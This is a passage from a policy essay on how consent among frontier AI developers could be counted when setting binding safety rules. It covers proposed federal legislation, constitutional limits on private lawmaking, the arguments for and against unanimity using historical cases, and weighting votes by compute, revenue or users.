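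King supports the bill but finds two gaps in its definitions. A developer counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend far more than $10 billion without qualifying. Officials could also raise the limit of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing. King would require a developer to meet only one of the two tests and would let officials lower the limit as well as raise it.

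Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. He has not written them as a bill, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, and VandeHei and Allen report what they would involve:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model from the time they began to train it or use it internally.
- A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
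- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

These duties would depend on what a model can do and how its developer uses it, so no firm could escape them by declining to sign. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei writes. According to Parekh, Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one its chief executive wants for everybody. One would expect this difference from a company that will accept stricter rules if its rivals must follow them too, but a company can also ask for a strict law that it does not expect to pass.

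OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems become. Parekh notes that the essay included no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. An official counting consent would have to decide whether OpenAI had agreed with Anthropic. Congress could pass either plan, or neither, without deciding whether the two companies agreed.

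Amodei would also leave people outside the industry other ways to act. He writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### The charge of regulatory capture

Direct legislation attracts the same suspicion as an industry agreement. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated firms had bent the rules in their own favour. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". An audit costing $20 million a year takes 0.4% of a developer's revenue if it earns $5 billion, and 40% if it earns $50 million. Sacks reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Karpf, who wants stronger enforcement, but both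 believe Anthropic's proposals would favour Anthropic.

Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about what he called an "Anthropic-written" safety bill circulating on Capitol Hill. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

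Anthropic drafted text for a federal law without any formal industry vote. In December Amodei conceded some faults in the text, which had leaked. He wrote that the company should not have presented it as a seemingly complete bill and that its provisions overriding state laws were too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

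Size tests only partly answer Sacks's objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies that do not train frontier models have no duties, and only very large companies face the most expensive assessment, but a small company may grow into a higher tier. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier. Whether they protect incumbents would depend on where Congress set the size limit and who paid for them.

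A legislature also gives people outside the industry a chance to change the text. Obernolte and Trahan first published a nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision, and the sponsors narrowed it before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. None of those legislators would have had a vote if only frontier developers were counted. A government that extends an agreement can hear from such people too, but it can usually only accept the firms' terms, strike out some of them or refuse.

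### What the Constitution allows

An American legislature also has a legal reason to write the rule itself. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal tonnage agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half of the miners. Those hours then bound the other producers in the scheme, and a similar procedure in each coal district set minimum wages. Joining was nominally voluntary, but a company that stayed out paid a 15% tax on its coal, while one that joined got 90% of it back.

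In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck the law down. Justice George Sutherland called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. The Court held that letting some producers regulate their competitors denied the competitors due process of law. It also held that Congress had no power over the miners' hours and wages. The Court soon abandoned that view of congressional power, but its objection to private lawmaking has lasted.

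Three years later, *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) showed that Congress could still make a rule depend on a vote. Under the Tobacco Inspection Act, the Secretary of Agriculture could require official inspection of all tobacco sold at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. Warehouse operators and auctioneers in North Carolina objected. The Court upheld the Act because Congress had written the regulation and the growers' vote was only a condition for applying it to their market.

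The most recent decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company, with directors from the telecommunications industry and other interested groups, forecasts what the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set what carriers must pay. The Court allowed this by six votes to three because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. The company must follow the FCC's rules and may not make policy, and the FCC can revise the company's figures.

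Under these cases, the answer depends on the kind of threshold. A statute that automatically gave legal force to whatever three of five developers agreed on would closely resemble the coal law, and the small number of firms would make the problem worse. Two-thirds of coal tonnage came from a great many mines, whereas two AI companies might hold two-thirds of a vote weighted by size and set terms for three direct competitors. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Congress could not let even one company, the passenger railroad Amtrak, help write standards that bound the freight railroads it competes with for track.

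Congress could instead write the audit rule itself and have it take effect once three of the five developers approve. *Currin* appears to permit that, but it offers little reason to want such a law. The tobacco law in that case gave a vote to the growers it was meant to protect from unfair prices, and none to the warehouse operators who had to change their business. A vote among AI developers would reverse this by letting the regulated firms decide whether the public received protection.

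A third design would let the firms propose terms that an agency could amend or reject, with the threshold deciding only which proposals the agency considers. This design has the best prospects under *Consumers' Research*, but the fit is imperfect because that case involved the narrow task of forecasting a subsidy's costs, whereas deciding how dangerous a model may be before its developer must withhold it is a policy decision. The agency would need to judge each proposal for itself. If it approved everything that three dominant firms sent it, their competitors could argue that the agency's control over those firms was only nominal.

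A statute that binds developers directly avoids the problem of firms governing their rivals. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, but they are supposed to be independent of the developers they assess, and the Department of Commerce would set the conditions for their licences.

### Slow legislatures and expert firms

The best objection to direct law is that Congress may not pass it in time. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law can adapt. Amodei made the same complaint in June, writing that legislation "moves very slowly" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

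Events since then support his view. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a new bill would still have to survive a presidential veto.

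The companies agreed on the White House Accord much faster, but extending it would also need an act of Congress, so extension would be no faster until lawmakers had set up the procedure. It might be faster after that. The Dutch ministry handled uncontested requests within weeks, whereas an American agency that writes binding rules normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for each change, which can take far longer.

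Congress can reduce the delay by writing less into the statute. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should also set up systems for generating rules. She discusses registers of frontier models and "regulatory markets", where licensed private regulators compete to meet goals the government sets. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers follow a similar idea, and King likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law.

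The shortage of technical knowledge is harder to overcome. Khan observes that most of the relevant expertise is inside the labs, and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the developers, using measurements they supply. Khan argues that if the firms shape the tests, even a neutral statute in effect becomes an industry regime. The firms would then keep much of their influence even under a law passed without their consent.

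Plain legal terms can cause similar trouble. In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. California's AI law has a different gap. Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

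Officials need the firms' information more than their approval. A statute can require a developer to open its records and let examiners test its models, and to keep doing so even if it dislikes the results. Khan would let firms contribute to the methods only if the agency publishes them, independent experts validate them, and the public body decides the final wording. The government would still need staff who can tell when a developer's advice is self-serving. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI about $100 million a year, and Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring specialists, because the labs can pay them much more.

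## The case for requiring every firm to agree

Extension and direct legislation both bind developers that object. A stricter rule would require every firm on the roll to consent, so a single refusal would block the terms. Thousands of Dutch employers would almost never all consent, but five AI developers might. An agreement that lacks one of the five may also be worth very little.

### What one missing developer can undo

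Suppose five developers would each build a dangerous kind of model, such as one that can design its own successor without human help. They would do so after 12, 14, 15, 18 and 24 months. They are considering an agreement that would slow each signatory by 12 months. The table shows what happens if one stays out.

| Firm outside the agreement | First dangerous model arrives after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
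| None | 24 months | 12 months |
| The firm 12 months away | 12 months | None |
| The firm 14 months away | 14 months | 2 months |
| The firm 15 months away | 15 months | 3 months |
| The firm 18 months away | 18 months | 6 months |
| The firm 24 months away | 24 months | 12 months |

By head count, support is 80% in every row but the first, yet the time gained ranges from nothing to the full 12 months. An agreement can gain no more time than its members' lead over the best developer outside it. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Alexander (2026) applies the same limit to a pause among the leading companies, which can last only as long as their joint lead over the nearest rival that keeps racing. The example therefore supports unanimity only among the firms near the front, because the slowest of the five could refuse without reducing the time gained.

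If each of five firms independently has a 10% chance a year of accidentally causing a disaster, and safeguards would cut that to 1%, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 41% if no firm adopts them, 14% if four do, and 5% if all five do. Adoption by four firms achieves most of the reduction, but the fifth firm then accounts for most of the remaining risk.

Both examples are reasons to cover every firm, which can be done without every firm's consent. A government would gain the same time by imposing the terms on the fifth developer. Consent becomes necessary if no government will bind the firm that refuses, as was the case in the United States at the end of 2026.

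Consent may also be worth having because firms comply more faithfully with terms they have accepted. Auditors depend on a developer's engineers to show them how a model works, and a developer that resents the audit can do only what the rule strictly requires, much as xAI meets California's law with a cursory safety framework. A firm that negotiated the terms has less reason to obstruct them and would find it awkward to challenge them in court. The Supreme Court faulted the 1935 coal law for letting some firms regulate unwilling competitors, and unanimity avoids that problem because every firm would have agreed.

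### Promises to slow down if others do

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it independently. The legislators turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not intend the framework to replace government action. They did not define a frontier laboratory or propose what the other labs should do if one declined.

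In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

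Anthropic had made the clearest conditional offer in June, in an essay from its research institute. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others did. It attached these conditions:

- Other developers at or near the frontier also slow down or pause, in a way that outsiders can verify.
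- The group includes several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, that stop under the same conditions.
- Each lab can check that the others have actually stopped.
- The terms specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

"We expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise, and the offer does not specify how many labs would be enough. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, so in practice the offer probably covers only slowing down.

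Anthropic's own safety policy, revised in early 2026, sets a different condition. The company would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026). If a rival caught up, the policy would no longer require Anthropic to delay, regardless of any agreement the rival had signed.

The chief executives divided their September proposals in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not anyone else did, but made limits on the rate of progress conditional on coordination across the industry. He also wrote, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that the slowdown should not exceed the lead of American companies over Chinese ones.

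Altman told OpenAI's staff on 11 September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Three days later he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. OpenAI will also admit evaluators, as Anthropic does, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both companies therefore act alone on measures that take little time, but wait for their rivals before slowing down.

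Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky even if every firm wants it, because courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without examining the firms' reasons. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop related work, and that the other developers should stop theirs until they have put precautions in place. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, but much more if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause hold to prove that an agreement existed. A unanimous pact would therefore probably need some government help, which removes part of its advantage over a statute.

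### Why a minimum makes each firm decisive

Many treaties contain a minimum participation clause, under which no country has to act until a stated number have ratified. The same clause would make Anthropic's offer more exact, because every developer would know whether its signature was the one needed to reach the required number.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds in two models that such agreements improve little on having no cooperation when many countries share the resource. He assumes that no third party can enforce an agreement, so each country must find it worthwhile to stay in. In one model, the number of signatories, the terms and how non-members behave all depend on one another, and an agreement lasts if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the other, countries deal with one another indefinitely and can punish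 a member that cheats, but only in ways that they would not prefer to renegotiate afterwards.

The earlier free-riding example shows more simply why the number of firms matters. A group of four of the five firms can last, because none of the four gains by leaving if the other three would then stop. The fifth firm does better outside. Together, the five gain 20, or 80% of the 25 they would gain if all took part. With 100 firms and the same costs and benefits, the lasting group still has only four members and achieves 4% of the possible gain.

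Five developers are thus much better placed than a hundred countries. But the agreement that lasts includes only four of them, and if the fifth is close to the front, the four may gain hardly any time.

A clause that requires all five signatures removes the fifth firm's reason to hold out, because a firm that refuses always gets 0. If only four signatures are required, each firm would rather be the one that stays out and gets 12, so it may wait for the others to sign first.

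However, the other four firms might go ahead even if the fifth refuses. They can drop the clause and net 2 each, which is better than nothing. A firm that expects this will refuse and collect its 12. The clause works only if the signatories can convince the last firm that they would abandon the agreement, and a developer that has publicly called a slowdown urgent may find that hard.

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries with a reason to free-ride accept a minimum participation clause that constrains them. They assume a three-stage game with no central enforcer, in which countries set the minimum and decide whether to join. In their model, enough countries join to make a difference, the minimum keeps them in, and the rest stay out. Carraro and colleagues offer this result as an explanation of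 why most environmental treaties have such clauses. The result supports requiring a minimum number of participants, but not requiring every country to join.

The experimental study *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) noted that almost every environmental treaty had a minimum participation requirement, but that little was known about how well these requirements worked.

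*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to AI researchers instead of companies. Employees who sign its proposed pledge would stop working on more capable models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) doubts that conditional pauses are easier to obtain than unconditional ones, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. He would have one lab pause first, using its own definition of a pause, and resume training if the others did not follow. In the example, the first firm to act loses 7 until another firm joins it, so it would need to be able to bear that loss in the meantime.

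### The nuclear utilities that all joined

American nuclear utilities all joined an industry safety body without a law requiring it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry body, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was formed that year (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO sends experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member and follows INPO's best practices (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

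Utilities joined INPO partly because they shared a reputation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the industry recognised that any one utility's actions affected all the others. An accident at a badly run plant could turn the public against the well-run ones. The utilities therefore gave INPO what the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls ample authority to press individual members to change.

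Insurance made it expensive for a utility to stay out of INPO. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators may have to contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant, so they in effect insure one another. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this led them to found INPO, and that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. A utility that left INPO would also still have faced government inspectors, because the NRC licenses every plant and can shut one down.

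Camacho writes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979. We can't credit this to INPO alone, because the NRC supervised the same plants throughout. INPO's record is better evidence that a whole industry will accept peer inspection if staying out is worse for each firm than joining.

Frontier developers are under much weaker pressure. No comparable law makes OpenAI help pay for a disaster that xAI causes, and no American regulator licenses their models. Nuclear utilities also mostly served separate territories, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one. Even in nuclear power, the pressure has worked less well on new companies. Camacho reports that several start-ups are balking at joining, although the reactor developer TerraPower has joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

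### The carmaker that would not sign

Henry Ford refused to sign the 1933 automobile code under the National Industrial Recovery Act. All the other carmakers signed, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. Time magazine reported that Ford objected to a collective bargaining clause, which might have brought unions into his factories, and to a provision that let a trade association he did not belong to examine his books. Wages were not the obstacle, since his company paid 50 cents an hour and its competitors paid 43 under the code.

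The code bound Ford whether he signed or not, but the government tried hard to get him to sign. Hugh Johnson, who ran the recovery programme, gave Ford until 5 September 1933 to sign if he wanted the Blue Eagle, the emblem that cooperating firms displayed. The Manawatu Times' *Henry Ford Defies President* (1933) reported that Ford would have to sign even if he announced higher wages and shorter hours. In August President Franklin Roosevelt had ordered government departments to buy only from suppliers that cooperated with the codes, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Industrial Recovery Act 1933-1935*. Pennsylvania, Maine and Tennessee announced they would not buy Ford's cars. Johnson also threatened to send the first clear violation to the Attorney General, Time reported.

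Ford answered that he did not need to sign as long as he complied, and he seems to have mostly complied. Johnson conceded this during a dispute over a government order for trucks, for which a Ford dealer had made the lowest bid. Time's *Eagle Balked* quotes Johnson as finding that the company had satisfactorily met the requirements, apart from technical points he considered immaterial. He still argued that the dealer should not get the contract.

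The boycott had some effect. At the end of June 1934, with Ford's dealers losing government business, Johnson announced that he had received an unsigned letter, apparently from the company, agreeing to comply with the code. He would lift the boycott once Ford signed a revised version, according to the newspaper report *Ford Yields to N.R.A*. Government agencies were buying from Ford again by the end of the year, according to the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation that sympathises with him.

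Ford's case counts partly against the claim that firms obey only what they have accepted. But the required wage was below what he already paid, so complying was easy. As for the clause Ford disliked, Johnson said that Ford's son Edsel had told him he would never put into effect anything that looked like collective bargaining. Similarly, a developer that already tests its models might obey a testing rule it had refused to sign, but resist an auditor who asked for its training records.

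### The least willing firm sets the terms

If the automobile code had needed every carmaker's signature, Henry Ford could have blocked it for the whole industry. He objected to its protection of collective bargaining, and the other firms could not have removed that to get his signature because the National Industrial Recovery Act required it in every code.

The same arithmetic applies to any term that firms can make stricter or looser. Suppose five developers would wait at most 90, 60, 45, 30 and 7 days, respectively, before using a new model to help build the next one. If all five must agree, the longest possible wait is 7 days. If only four must agree before the government extends the terms to the rest, the longest possible wait is 30 days, and if only three must agree, it is 45.

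The White House Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development, which fits this pattern, but too little of its drafting history is public to prove it.

Requiring unanimity also makes an agreement more likely to fail by chance. If each of five firms independently has a 90% probability of accepting some reasonable text, all five accept it 59% of the time, while at least four do so 92% of the time. Each firm also has a veto, whatever its size, so the others have to win over the least willing one, which can hold off signing and ask for concessions such as an exemption for its own products or a later starting date.

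A firm that withholds consent may well be the one whose haste made the others want an agreement. The Swiss government extended wage agreements to low-paying employers without waiting for them to consent.

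## Firms, compute, revenue or users as the measure of consent

Any rule that lets some developers bind the others must specify how much each developer's consent counts. It can give each firm one vote. It can also weight votes by compute (a sign of a firm's capacity to build dangerous systems), revenue (a sign of what the firm stands to lose) or users (a sign of how many people its models reach). These methods give very different results for the five leading developers.

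The compute figures in the table come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the chips each developer uses, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the chips that companies own. Both measure a firm's chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match them on paper in operations per second. Epoch AI's 90% ranges are in brackets. Anthropic's revenue comes from a securities filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's comes from documents it gave its investors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Most of the user counts come from the companies' own announcements, some more than a year old.

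| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Compute owned, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Very little | $50 billion a year at the September 2026 rate | Over 900 million a week, March 2026 |
| Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | About 5 | $403 billion in 2025, whole company | Over 750 million a month, Gemini app, end of 2025 |
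| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Very little | $81 billion a year at the October 2026 rate | No comparable total; over 11,900 customers worth $100,000 or more a year, September 2026 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | About 2.3 | $201 billion in 2025, whole company | 1 billion a month, Meta AI, May 2025 |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | About 0.55 | No comparable figure | About 600 million a month, X and Grok together, January 2026 |

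OpenAI ranks first by compute used but close to last by compute owned, where Google leads. Anthropic earns more revenue from AI than OpenAI, but both have much less total revenue than Google and Meta. OpenAI and Meta rank near the top by users. Every developer except xAI ranks first or second on some measure and will probably argue for using that one.

### What counts as one firm

A head count gives each developer an equal say because each would have to obey the rule. An official needs a list of companies but does not have to audit their chips or accounts. The main difficulty is deciding which companies count as separate.

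SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The number of developers stayed the same, but the interests behind xAI's vote changed, because SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments at up to $15 billion a year. A rule that slowed Anthropic's training could reduce that income, so SpaceX's vote would partly reflect its interest as a compute supplier.

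Shareholdings connect other developers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. None of these shares carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board. Google therefore can't order Anthropic to sign an agreement, though it gains when Anthropic's value rises.

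Google also has influence as a supplier. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. Lichtenberg adds that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, sees deep conflicts of interest in them.

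Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. It held 27% of OpenAI after the company became a public benefit corporation, and Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimates that a large fundraising round early in 2026 reduced this to about 23%. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to the end of September, or 11% of the total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. If both companies are counted, their consents may not be independent.

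A statute could ignore shareholdings that fall short of control and give each of the five developers one vote. It could instead give one vote to each group of firms connected by shareholdings above some percentage. At 10%, Google and Anthropic would share a vote, leaving four votes in total. At 5%, there might be only three, because Siegler estimates that Amazon will own about 6% of OpenAI if it completes its promised investments. Amazon has a larger stake in Anthropic, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then form one group, and the three competitors would have to agree on how to cast its vote.

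The control test is more workable. It counts two firms under common control as one, so a company cannot gain a second vote by turning its laboratory into a subsidiary. Officials could also require firms to disclose large shareholdings and supply contracts, so that readers could see when consents came from connected firms.

### Chips owned and chips used

Of the four measures, compute is the most closely tied to the danger that a safety rule addresses, because developers need a great deal of it to train and run frontier models. But the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them.

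OpenAI rents most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership data attributes rented chips to the cloud company. If votes among the five developers were proportional to chip ownership, Google would have about 64% of them, Meta 29% and xAI 7%, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost none. Google would even gain votes from chips on which Anthropic trains Claude. If all large chip owners could vote, most of the votes would go to five cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI calculates together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

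Votes based on use are spread more evenly. The middle estimates in the table would give OpenAI 28%, Google 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. Use is much harder to establish, but it is the better basis for a safety rule because the developer that runs the chips decides what to train on them.

Epoch AI has to infer each developer's compute from scattered evidence. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the researchers estimate the number of chips from this capacity, using the types Nvidia was selling at the time and the power each type draws. For Anthropic, they rely mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A regulator who used that figure would be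 basing Anthropic's voting weight on a claim by OpenAI, another voter.

According to the memo, Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025 ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year, its chips are cheaper, or the two figures are based on different accounting.

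Google and Meta are harder still, because each divides its chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Gemini models for companies that pay for them. How Google classifies these chips could decide a vote. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI support an agreement, and Google and Meta oppose it:

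| Google's compute use | Million H100e | Supporters' share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 1.01 | 64% |
| Middle estimate | 1.58 | 58% |
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 2.55 | 50% |

With the other four developers held at their middle estimates, the agreement passes a 60% threshold in the first case and fails in the other two. Google could improve its chances of blocking the agreement by counting more of its chips as frontier AI.

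Leasing compute can also shift votes between firms. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e. On the 2025 figures, moving those chips from xAI's column to Anthropic's would cut xAI's share from 10% to 5% and raise Anthropic's from 19% to 24%. A firm that wanted more votes could rent chips shortly before the count, though averaging use over a year would make this expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic already had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, for ordinary business reasons.

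Developers can also hide compute, because cloud companies run other firms' models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. Whether it is counted can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. A developer that wanted a smaller weight could shift more of its work to a partner's account.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents also has limits. The figures are based on the manufacturer's specifications, but a chip's real performance depends on the task. They also combine compute used for training with compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so an official concerned about new and more dangerous models might count only the half that went to research and development.

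Even good estimates soon go out of date. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year. If those forecasts were right, the gap between the two companies in the table has mostly closed.

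### Revenue and the cloud providers' share

A rule that delays every new model costs a firm more if it sells more, so revenue is a reasonable sign of a developer's economic stake. Companies already record revenue in their accounts, which publicly traded companies must publish. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue appeared to fall by $20 billion in the autumn of 2026 even though its sales had not dropped.

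Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its recent rate. In September, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion, and in October they corrected it to about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales through cloud partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

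Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can reach different answers. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the company's revenue would be 6% to 10% lower if it recorded only its own share.

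Later figures point to a larger reduction. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's fees to its cloud partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they totaled at least that much. Its revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so the fees were at least 16% of revenue. The table applies that percentage to Anthropic's October figure and shows how votes would divide between the two companies depending on how partner sales are treated.

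| Treatment of sales through partners | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $50 billion | $81 billion | 38% |
| Full price for both | $70 billion | $81 billion | 46% |
| Only the developer's share for both | $50 billion | $68 billion at most | 42% or more |

The OpenAI figures are from September and Anthropic's are from October, which slightly favours Anthropic. Using either accounting method for both companies would give OpenAI more weight than their own reports do, so a statute that relied on self-reported revenue would give extra weight to the firm with the more generous accounting.

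When sales grow this fast, the period matters more than the method. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Late in 2026, a law that used the last full calendar year would therefore give Anthropic a weight based on about one-eighteenth of its current rate. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later, so OpenAI would have led Anthropic on the older figures but trails it on the newer ones. Annualised figures are more current, but a firm can raise them by choosing a good month.

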